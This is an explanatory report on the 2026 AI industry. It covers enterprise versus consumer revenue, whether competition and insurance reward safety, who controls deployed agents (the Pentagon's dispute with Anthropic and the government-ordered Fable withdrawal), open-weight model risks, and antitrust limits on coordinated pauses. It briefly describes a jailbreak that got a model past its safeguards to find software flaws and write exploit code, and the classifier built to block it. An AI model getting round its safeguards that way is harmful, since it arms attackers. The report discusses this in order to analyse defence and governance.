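Anthropic fits the expected pattern for a component seller. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage-based fees and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. This split is only a rough guide to who the customers are, because some subscribers are businesses. But EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts the enterprise share at 80%. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

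OpenAI is the main exception. ChatGPT made this vertical firm a consumer company, yet it now earns most of its money from businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than OpenAI expected, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Consumers had provided about 60% of revenue at the start of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in November that most revenue came from enterprise sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026). In May, Gertz and Kilcrease had cited a projection that enterprises would provide around 40% of OpenAI's revenue by 2030.

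Google and Meta are closer to typical vertical firms, since both have huge consumer products and use AI internally to sell advertising, though Google also sells software and computing power to businesses. Among the platforms, Apple sells mostly to consumers, while Microsoft often sells to companies. DeepSeek is an unusual component seller because someone who downloads its model for free has no payment to withhold if the model is unsafe.

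A component seller can also serve consumers indirectly. If a toy company puts a chatbot in a doll, the model maker's customer is an enterprise, but the users are children. The model maker has a commercial reason to protect them only if the toy company has one too, or if the model maker is likely to be named in the news.

### The argument that competition rewards safety

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, makes the most direct case for competition. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) argues that when two labs offer models with similar abilities, large corporate buyers will choose the safer one. Insurers, directors and chief executives have reasons to ask about risk before a company signs a contract, so a lab with a bad safety record loses business. Frazier suggests that companies may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some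 versions of ChatGPT for this reason. The market would then reward labs that invest in safety without a regulator having to decide which methods work.

Gertz and Kilcrease also think enterprise demand could start a "race to the top". *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors.

Frazier accepts that the argument depends on buyers being informed and having a range of models to choose from. He also accepts that consumers are far from having that range, since OpenAI had about 60% of the consumer market. He concedes that more labs at the frontier could make a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights more likely, but he prefers that risk to concentration, which he thinks guarantees stagnation. His historical evidence is that the telegraph company Western Union charged high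 prices and neglected its network when it had little competition. This shows that a monopoly can serve its customers badly, but it provides little evidence about harm to people who aren't customers.

### Can buyers tell which model is safer?

Suppose a safer model costs $15 more per user to provide and is worth $20 more to the buyer. Both sides would gain from the sale. But if buyers can't tell the two models apart, they will pay the same price for either, and the developer that spent the extra $15 will earn $15 less per user. Developers may therefore not offer the safer model, even though buyers would pay for it.

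Model cards follow no common standard and are read mainly by technical specialists. Gertz and Kilcrease find that a business choosing between applications would struggle to use them to judge its own risks. Outside assessments by groups such as METR and Epoch AI are also aimed mostly at researchers. Some companies respond by letting their legal and security teams ban AI or confine it to low-risk tasks. This is a sensible precaution, but the developer learns little about which safeguard would have won the sale.

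Frazier thinks information is improving, partly because California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose some of their safety practices. The biggest buyers can also ask for more information than developers publish. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months, an average of almost $1.7 billion each. A customer of that size can afford its own testing team, unlike Anthropic's roughly 40 million small customers.

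Developers compete more readily on features that everyone can see. After OpenAI began testing ads in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay ad-free. Any user can check that promise, but it is much harder to check a claim that a model resists misuse.

### Reliability and harm to strangers

Even well-informed buyers may want a different kind of safety from the kind the public needs. Buyers want reliable products, which do what they ask without errors that hurt them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers can leave a seller whose product hurts them, so the seller faces market pressure as well as the threat of lawsuits. Market pressure does much less to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders, which include most of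 the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about.

The same safety feature sometimes protects both the customer and third parties. An agent that ignores instructions hidden in a message won't send the furniture shop's money to a fraudster or send strangers false payment links. If the shop's expected savings cover the cost of that protection, the strangers are protected without having to pay.

A more reliable model is not necessarily safer when the danger comes from another customer. A filter that stops a model from helping to create a pathogen protects everyone, but a furniture shop that never asks about pathogens notices it only through a higher price or an occasional mistaken refusal. Greater reliability can add to the danger, because a model that follows complicated instructions without mistakes is more useful to poisoners as well as to shopkeepers.

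OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face break-in in July are consistent with this distinction. People familiar with OpenAI's finances said in late September that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). OpenAI had reported no effect on its customers' data, so most of them had little selfish reason to leave. Sales might have grown faster without the incident, though, and some customers may have demanded changes privately.

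Protecting people who aren't customers can also mean turning customers away. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate includes purely commercial breaches, so many of the breaches may have endangered nobody, but it gives some idea of how much revenue strict enforcement could put at risk.

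### Why customers leave

The third requirement of the argument for competition is that customers can switch, and enterprise customers generally can. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

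Customers reportedly switch between AI developers mostly for performance and price. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. There is no sign that safety affected these decisions, though it may matter in others that never become public.

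Easy switching also adds to the pressure to release quickly. Suppose a developer delays a model by a month for more testing, which a customer values at $20,000. If a rival's new model would save that customer $50,000 in the meantime, the customer will leave. Buyers can also switch away from an unsafe developer, but they can measure a delay much more easily than a lack of safety.

Anthropic has been offering discounts to enterprise customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts should make a late release less costly for Anthropic. They also weaken customers' threat to leave over a safety failure, unless the contract lets them end it after such a failure.

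### What a government contract can require

Governments could use their purchases to set standards that other buyers can't negotiate for themselves. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend this, and suggest that requirements in government contracts could become industry standards. A small company would then benefit from tests that a defence ministry had demanded.

How much one customer's safety requirements benefit others depends on what the contract covers. Developers can sell the same model with different protections, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, so a government that asks for a stricter filter may get one that no other customer has. If it instead requires better protection against theft of the model's weights, everyone benefits, because the developer can't secure the weights for only one customer.

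Procurement conditions also influence some strategies more easily than others. A component seller that wants government work has to meet them, but a firm that earns its money from advertising can do without the contract.

### Whether insurers can put a price on safety

Insurance could make a firm consider harm that it would otherwise ignore. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100,000. A precaution that costs $300,000 and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, but the company won't buy it because it would save only $50,000 itself.

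If the law requires the company to insure against the full $100 million, a fair premium is about $1 million. An insurer that can verify the precaution will cut the premium by $500,000, so the company now gains by taking it. If the insurer can't tell whether the precaution is in place, the premium stays the same. Insured firms then have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

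Insurers need to know which precautions work. *Operational Agency* cites earlier research finding that cyber insurers have struggled to work this out, despite sending customers ever more detailed questionnaires. Some insurers are now avoiding AI risks instead of pricing them. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, has written three optional clauses that let general liability policies exclude various injuries and damage caused by generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors.

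Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption in most kinds of policy, but that some insurers would probably charge extra to cover the risk instead, because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, which may make it more careful or discourage it from using AI. It also removes the insurer's financial reason to check the deployer's precautions.

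*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. For example, Munich Re emphasises cover for models whose performance declines over time, and Armilla for false statements by a model. Both are mainly failures of reliability. The study relied on public descriptions, so it shows what insurers advertise but not which claims they would pay.

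Leung and colleagues consider shared failures the hardest new problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the shops use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. A component seller that wins more customers can therefore make them harder to insure.

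Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, but probably won't unless governments intervene. He proposes requiring the major developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers couldn't meet the requirement simply by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' precautions, since all the members would share the cost of one member's disaster. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

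## Who controls a deployed agent

Insurers and careful buyers do most of their checking before an agent starts work. Once it is running, somebody has to notice when it goes wrong and be able to correct or stop it. That takes several powers, and a firm that has one often lacks the others.

### Six powers

Changing the model means retraining it or replacing it with a version that behaves differently. Setting the agent's rules means deciding what people may use it for and what it should refuse to do. Seeing its activity means having a record of the instructions it receives and the actions it takes. Limiting its tools means deciding which databases, payment systems and other programs it can reach. Cutting off access means making the model, or the whole agent, unavailable. Choosing the default means deciding which agent or model people get if they don't pick one.

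The table shows who usually holds each power. Its entries are inferences from how the strategies work, and individual contracts differ. The component column applies to model makers that sell access online.

| Power | Platform strategy | Vertical strategy | Component strategy | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Platform owner if the model is its own, otherwise the model maker | The integrated firm | Model maker | Anyone with a copy |
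| Set its rules | Platform owner, then the builder within the owner's terms | The integrated firm | Model maker through its usage policy, then the deployer | Whoever runs the copy, since a licence is hard to enforce |
| See its activity | Platform owner and builder, each in part | The integrated firm | Deployer in full, model maker in part | Whoever runs the copy |
| Limit its tools | Platform owner through permissions, then the builder | The integrated firm | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
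| Cut off access | Platform owner | The integrated firm | Model maker or deployer | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy only |
| Choose the default | Platform owner | The integrated firm | Deployer | Deployer |

These powers differ in precision. If the furniture shop's agent starts promising refunds that the shop's policy forbids, the shop can lower the refund limit from $200 to zero within minutes. That stops the losses, and the agent can still look up orders. The model maker can train a later version to make fewer such promises, but this takes much longer. The maker's only quick remedy may be to cut the shop off, which would stop the whole agent.

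Governments don't appear in the table because they usually act through the firms listed in it. They can refuse to buy from a firm whose terms they dislike or order it to use one of its powers, and the American government did both to Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order stating that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was selling a component, and the department and its contractors decided where to use it.

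Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the terms that caused the dispute. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for national security work but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The dispute was therefore about who could rule out a use that the law might allow.

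On 27 February, Hegseth publicly directed the department to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. An order of 6 March allowed up to 180 days for the removal.

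Axios reports that OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon cut Anthropic off. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

The department's stated reasons were largely about control. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights and its refusal to allow all lawful uses. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.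 Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains.

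That law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also considered the lack of a kill switch irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and saw no sign that Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

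Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that for now the second label stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

In the table's terms, Anthropic could change the model and set contractual rules, while the department, as its customer, could choose another supplier. The department's power proved stronger because another supplier was ready. Replacing Claude still took time, and Anthropic complained that the department called it a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. This temporary dependence wasn't enough to make the department accept the two bans.

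The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects to the California ruling because uncertainty arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). A commander can't rely on software if its maker might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have met part of that concern by promising not to alter a delivered version without notice, but that would not have settled what later versions would refuse to do.

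An open-weight model would have removed the Pentagon's worry, because a supplier can't alter a copy that the customer runs. But the supplier could then have enforced either ban only by suing over the licence.

The cost of refusing was large but bearable for Anthropic. The company gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it went on to earn $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Government lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI: Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Some consumers evidently approved of the refusal, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. A smaller supplier that depended on government work would find it much harder to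 refuse. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The June withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted cybersecurity partners. Later that month, the government made Anthropic use its power to cut off access.

Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably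 check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude, had prompted Fable to find several weaknesses in software. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

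Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not a special danger. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Those models included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other companies can repeat the test. If the result is right, the order took away something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

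Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners' use of AI, since President Trump had publicly attacked the company. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

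Everyone using the two models lost access, including customers who reached Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The order was meant to prevent hacking, but it also took Mythos away from cybersecurity partners who used it for defence. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but many other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting when the controls ended on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

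The disruption could have been much worse, but Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and few businesses are likely to have depended on models that were three days old. If the furniture shop had moved its agent to Fable on 10 June, it would have spent that weekend moving back to an older model and retesting its harness. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, treats the episode as a warning to companies that use AI in customer service. A shop that keeps a second model ready has to do some extra testing, but it can carry on if the first becomes unavailable.

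A single point of control therefore worked quickly, because one letter to one company stopped a model everywhere, even on other companies' clouds. But it was crude, because the government wanted to exclude foreigners and Anthropic could immediately do so only by excluding everybody. A bank that already checks its customers' identities could have applied the order more precisely.

The episode also gave the government influence over how Anthropic develops and releases models. Anthropic promised to show officials its most capable new models before release and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. Bove notes that the company faced the threat of another shutdown as it planned to sell shares.

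Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, draws a broader lesson about dependence and compares the American government's approach to China's, in which the state asserts control over AI. A European business that buys an American model depends on the American government as well as on the supplier.

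### The risks of having few controllers

Most prominent agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a fault in one model can affect thousands of deployers at once. Using different models may protect deployers less than it appears to. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

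When agents share a model, more of them fail together, even if the total number of failures doesn't rise. The argument against a shared model is strongest where harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, patients can go elsewhere when agents fail at a tenth of hospitals, but have nowhere to go when they fail at all of them. When furniture shops' agents stop answering complaints, customers are only annoyed, however many shops are affected. A widely used model is also a more tempting target, because an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against every deployer. However, a maker with more customers has more income to spend on preventing faults. There is little direct evidence on how often agents with the same model fail together, so the argument about shared failures rests mostly on reasoning.

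Dependence may also make a firm too important to discipline. If hospitals, banks and government offices all relied on one supplier, officials might hesitate to order its model withdrawn, because that would hurt them too. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion didn't protect it from the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. But the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove a supplier it called a security risk, and the Commerce Department acted against models that almost nobody yet relied on. Both agencies could also expect users to find alternatives. Disciplining a firm would be harder if its model had been in use for years and had no close rival.

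The broadest objection concerns the power that a controller would have over ordinary life. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, examines it in a November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. Colville (2026), who co-wrote the report, sets out the argument in an article, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. All the major American AI companies have released personal agents for the general public since the middle of 2026. Colville believes that each company wants its agent to become the one place where people shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with public services.

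A firm that achieved this could charge shops high commissions for access to customers. It could recommend the products of whoever paid it, or use what it knew about people to work out the highest price each would accept. Colville also worries about political power, because the firm could influence what news people see and threaten to withhold services they need. The companies best placed to do this already own much of what an agent must connect to. Colville lists 29 Google products that tie in with Google's assistant, and 18 Microsoft products that tie in with Microsoft's.

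These are predictions about what a dominant firm would do, and Colville accepts that the risks are lower where users can easily change agents. Much therefore depends on the cost of leaving. If changing assistants would cost a user $300, the owner could steer that user to 20 worse options that each cost $15 more, such as the table in this example, before leaving became worthwhile. It could probably go further, because the user may never learn about the better options.

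An earlier Open Markets Institute report, Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, proposes that agents either act for their users or make clear when they are acting for a company. Disclosure would be much more useful to users who can switch than to those who can't.

Marciniak sees the greatest risk from private control where people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. In June, Fable's users got little explanation and had no way to appeal, but they could turn to other models. The kind of personal agent Colville describes could meet all four conditions.

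### What few controllers make easier

Concentrated control also has practical advantages, and the June withdrawal is some of the best evidence for them. Within 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic reports that it works in over 99% of cases. Every Fable user got this protection without installing anything. A central fix also applies its drawbacks to every user, and this one led to more mistaken refusals of harmless coding requests.

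A central provider can detect some kinds of misuse that its customers can't. Suppose a criminal splits an attack among 50 accounts, so that each makes only a few harmless-looking requests. A deployer that serves one of those accounts would have no reason to be suspicious, but the provider can compare all 50. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable to be kept for 30 days, a policy it admits some of them dislike. The same records would help a company that wanted to exploit its users in the ways Colville describes.

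Governments also have someone to hold to account. Officials knew whom to contact about Fable, and they obtained a fix and a promise of early access. A developer can also hold a government to account, since Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court. Hundreds of small suppliers would be harder to supervise, and few of them could afford such a lawsuit.

The advantages come from the power to change a model, watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users, while Colville mostly fears the power to choose defaults and write rules that favour the owner's partners. One firm doesn't have to hold all these powers. A model maker could keep the ability to repair its model while users decide which agent runs on their phones and which shops it consults. Control of the records is the hardest to separate, because both safety work and exploitation depend on them. A firm could reduce that conflict by giving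 its security team access to the records but not its advertising team, though outsiders would need a way to check this.

The events of 2026 also suggest that it matters whether there is one controller or several. The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI had a comparable model, and Fable's users had other models to fall back on. With three or four suppliers, each can still repair its own model quickly, and an error by one supplier, or by a government giving it orders, doesn't have to stop everything.

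### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model has no central controller. If the furniture shop had been running its own copy of one in June, no order to the developer could have switched it off. That is valuable to a foreign business, or to a defender like Hugging Face that needs a model its supplier can't restrict, but it also means nobody can withdraw a dangerous copy.

Governments can do little to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Before it did, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed the model's hacking abilities and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

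Forkast, a news site, reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while American frontier models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and Forkast notes that users can quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models. Anyone can also copy K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights to another site.

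The two governments therefore had a warning before Moonshot published the weights but no evident way to act on it. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence may influence companies that worry about lawsuits but has very little effect on criminals.

Developers of open-weight models also have a weak financial reason to keep improving safety after release. Suppose a fault costs a model's users $10 million a year and would cost $2 million to fix. If the developer itself hosts all use of the model, customers might pay up to $10 million more for a safer service, so the fix is well worth making. If it hosts only a tenth of the use, and everyone else runs free copies, it can recover at most $1 million. It would then lose money on the fix unless it expected to gain in other ways, such as a better reputation for its next model. (The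 numbers are invented.)

Once a model's weights are public, people other than the developer can fix some of its faults. A deployer has a good reason to install a patch that stops fraudsters from tricking its agent, and an outside programmer may even write one. But a criminal won't install a patch that makes the model refuse to help with crime. Safety work after release can protect careful users from accidents, but it can do almost nothing about deliberate misuse of the copies already in circulation, so investment in preventing misuse has to come before release.

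Moonshot made such an investment in K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released through its own apps and online service on 23 October and planned to publish as open weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills rather than persuade it to use skills it already has.

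Moonshot measured the effect by asking models to exploit real flaws in software:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, doubling its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version had gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, K3, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The released model still succeeds almost two and a half times as often as K3.

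The commercial cost seems to have been modest. Moonshot reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The company may have lost some customers who wanted help with security testing, since finding a weakness takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or attack it.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch. The company could have kept quiet about the stronger version, or released it and claimed the higher score. By its own figures, the cuts achieved their stated aim, because they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model, which was already available, to below it. An attacker who wants the stronger hacking tool can therefore download DeepSeek's model.

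## Competition law and agreements between developers

Moonshot cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills to just below the level of a rival's open model, and it had little commercial reason to cut further on its own. The race models generally support a common rule, because it would stop any developer from gaining by moving faster than the rest. But if the developers wrote such a rule themselves, they would be competitors agreeing to delay their products, and competition law exists largely to prevent agreements of that kind.

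Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. These usually include price fixing and agreements to limit output.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers agree to delay their next models by a month. Their customers lose $300 million by waiting for better products, but the delay prevents an expected $1 billion of harm to people who aren't customers. Society gains $700 million overall, but a court that considers only the effects on competition and customers would count a $300 million loss.

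### Joint safety work that the law already allows

Most joint safety work doesn't limit anyone's output, so it carries much less legal risk than agreements that do. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings. A company that loses an antitrust case normally pays three times the harm it caused, but the act can limit this to the actual harm.

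Two developers could therefore test each other's models for deception. OpenAI and Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, though ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain it.

Companies can also share some information about attacks, because a 2015 cybersecurity law exempts the exchange of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. If a criminal splits an attack among accounts at several AI companies, one company could probably use this exemption to warn the others. It is less clear whether the law covers research on a model that misbehaves without any attacker.

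Common standards also have some protection. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, notes that Congress extended rule-of-reason treatment to organisations that develop technical standards. Developers could use such an organisation to agree on how to test a model or report an incident, but they couldn't safely use it to exclude a competitor whose product was just as safe.

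Companies lack certainty about how US regulators will treat agreements between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024 and did not ask the public whether to replace them until February 2026. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, urged the agencies to promise that they would ordinarily not challenge joint research, standards and safety testing. Abbott thinks regulators deter too much cooperation, but even this proposal would not protect "naked" agreements on price or output. In the meantime, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review, a statement of how the department views a planned arrangement.

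### Where an agreement to slow down would stand

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the best-developed plan for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until somebody found a remedy.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) finds that the legal risk of a pause rises with the strength of the commitment. A developer that pauses alone under public pressure breaks no rule, because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tells each developer when to stop, are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but they still let one firm's failed test hold back another firm's product. A formal agreement to pause together could be illegal per se. Notification, verification and penalties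 would make the pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement.

Developers might lose even if a court judges their agreement under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a developer's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves the agreement.

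The developers could also argue that slower research need not mean less output today. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from capability research to serving customers, so the labs could sell more of their existing models, though better ones would arrive later. But the model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show that customers would be better off.

Legislation would avoid most of these difficulties. If a statute ordered developers to stop at a certain threshold, they would not need an agreement with each other to do so.

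### The request for an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. However, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

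Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Investors use "moat" to mean whatever protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

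Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them on 18 September, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that an essay and some approving replies amounted to an agreement. Altman's reply welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not promise to delay a product.

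The objection that rules protect leading developers from competition is stronger for some rules than for others. A $50 million audit would equal about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500 million. A rule with high fixed costs therefore protects the leaders. A limit on the speed of frontier development could instead help smaller firms for a while by letting them catch up.

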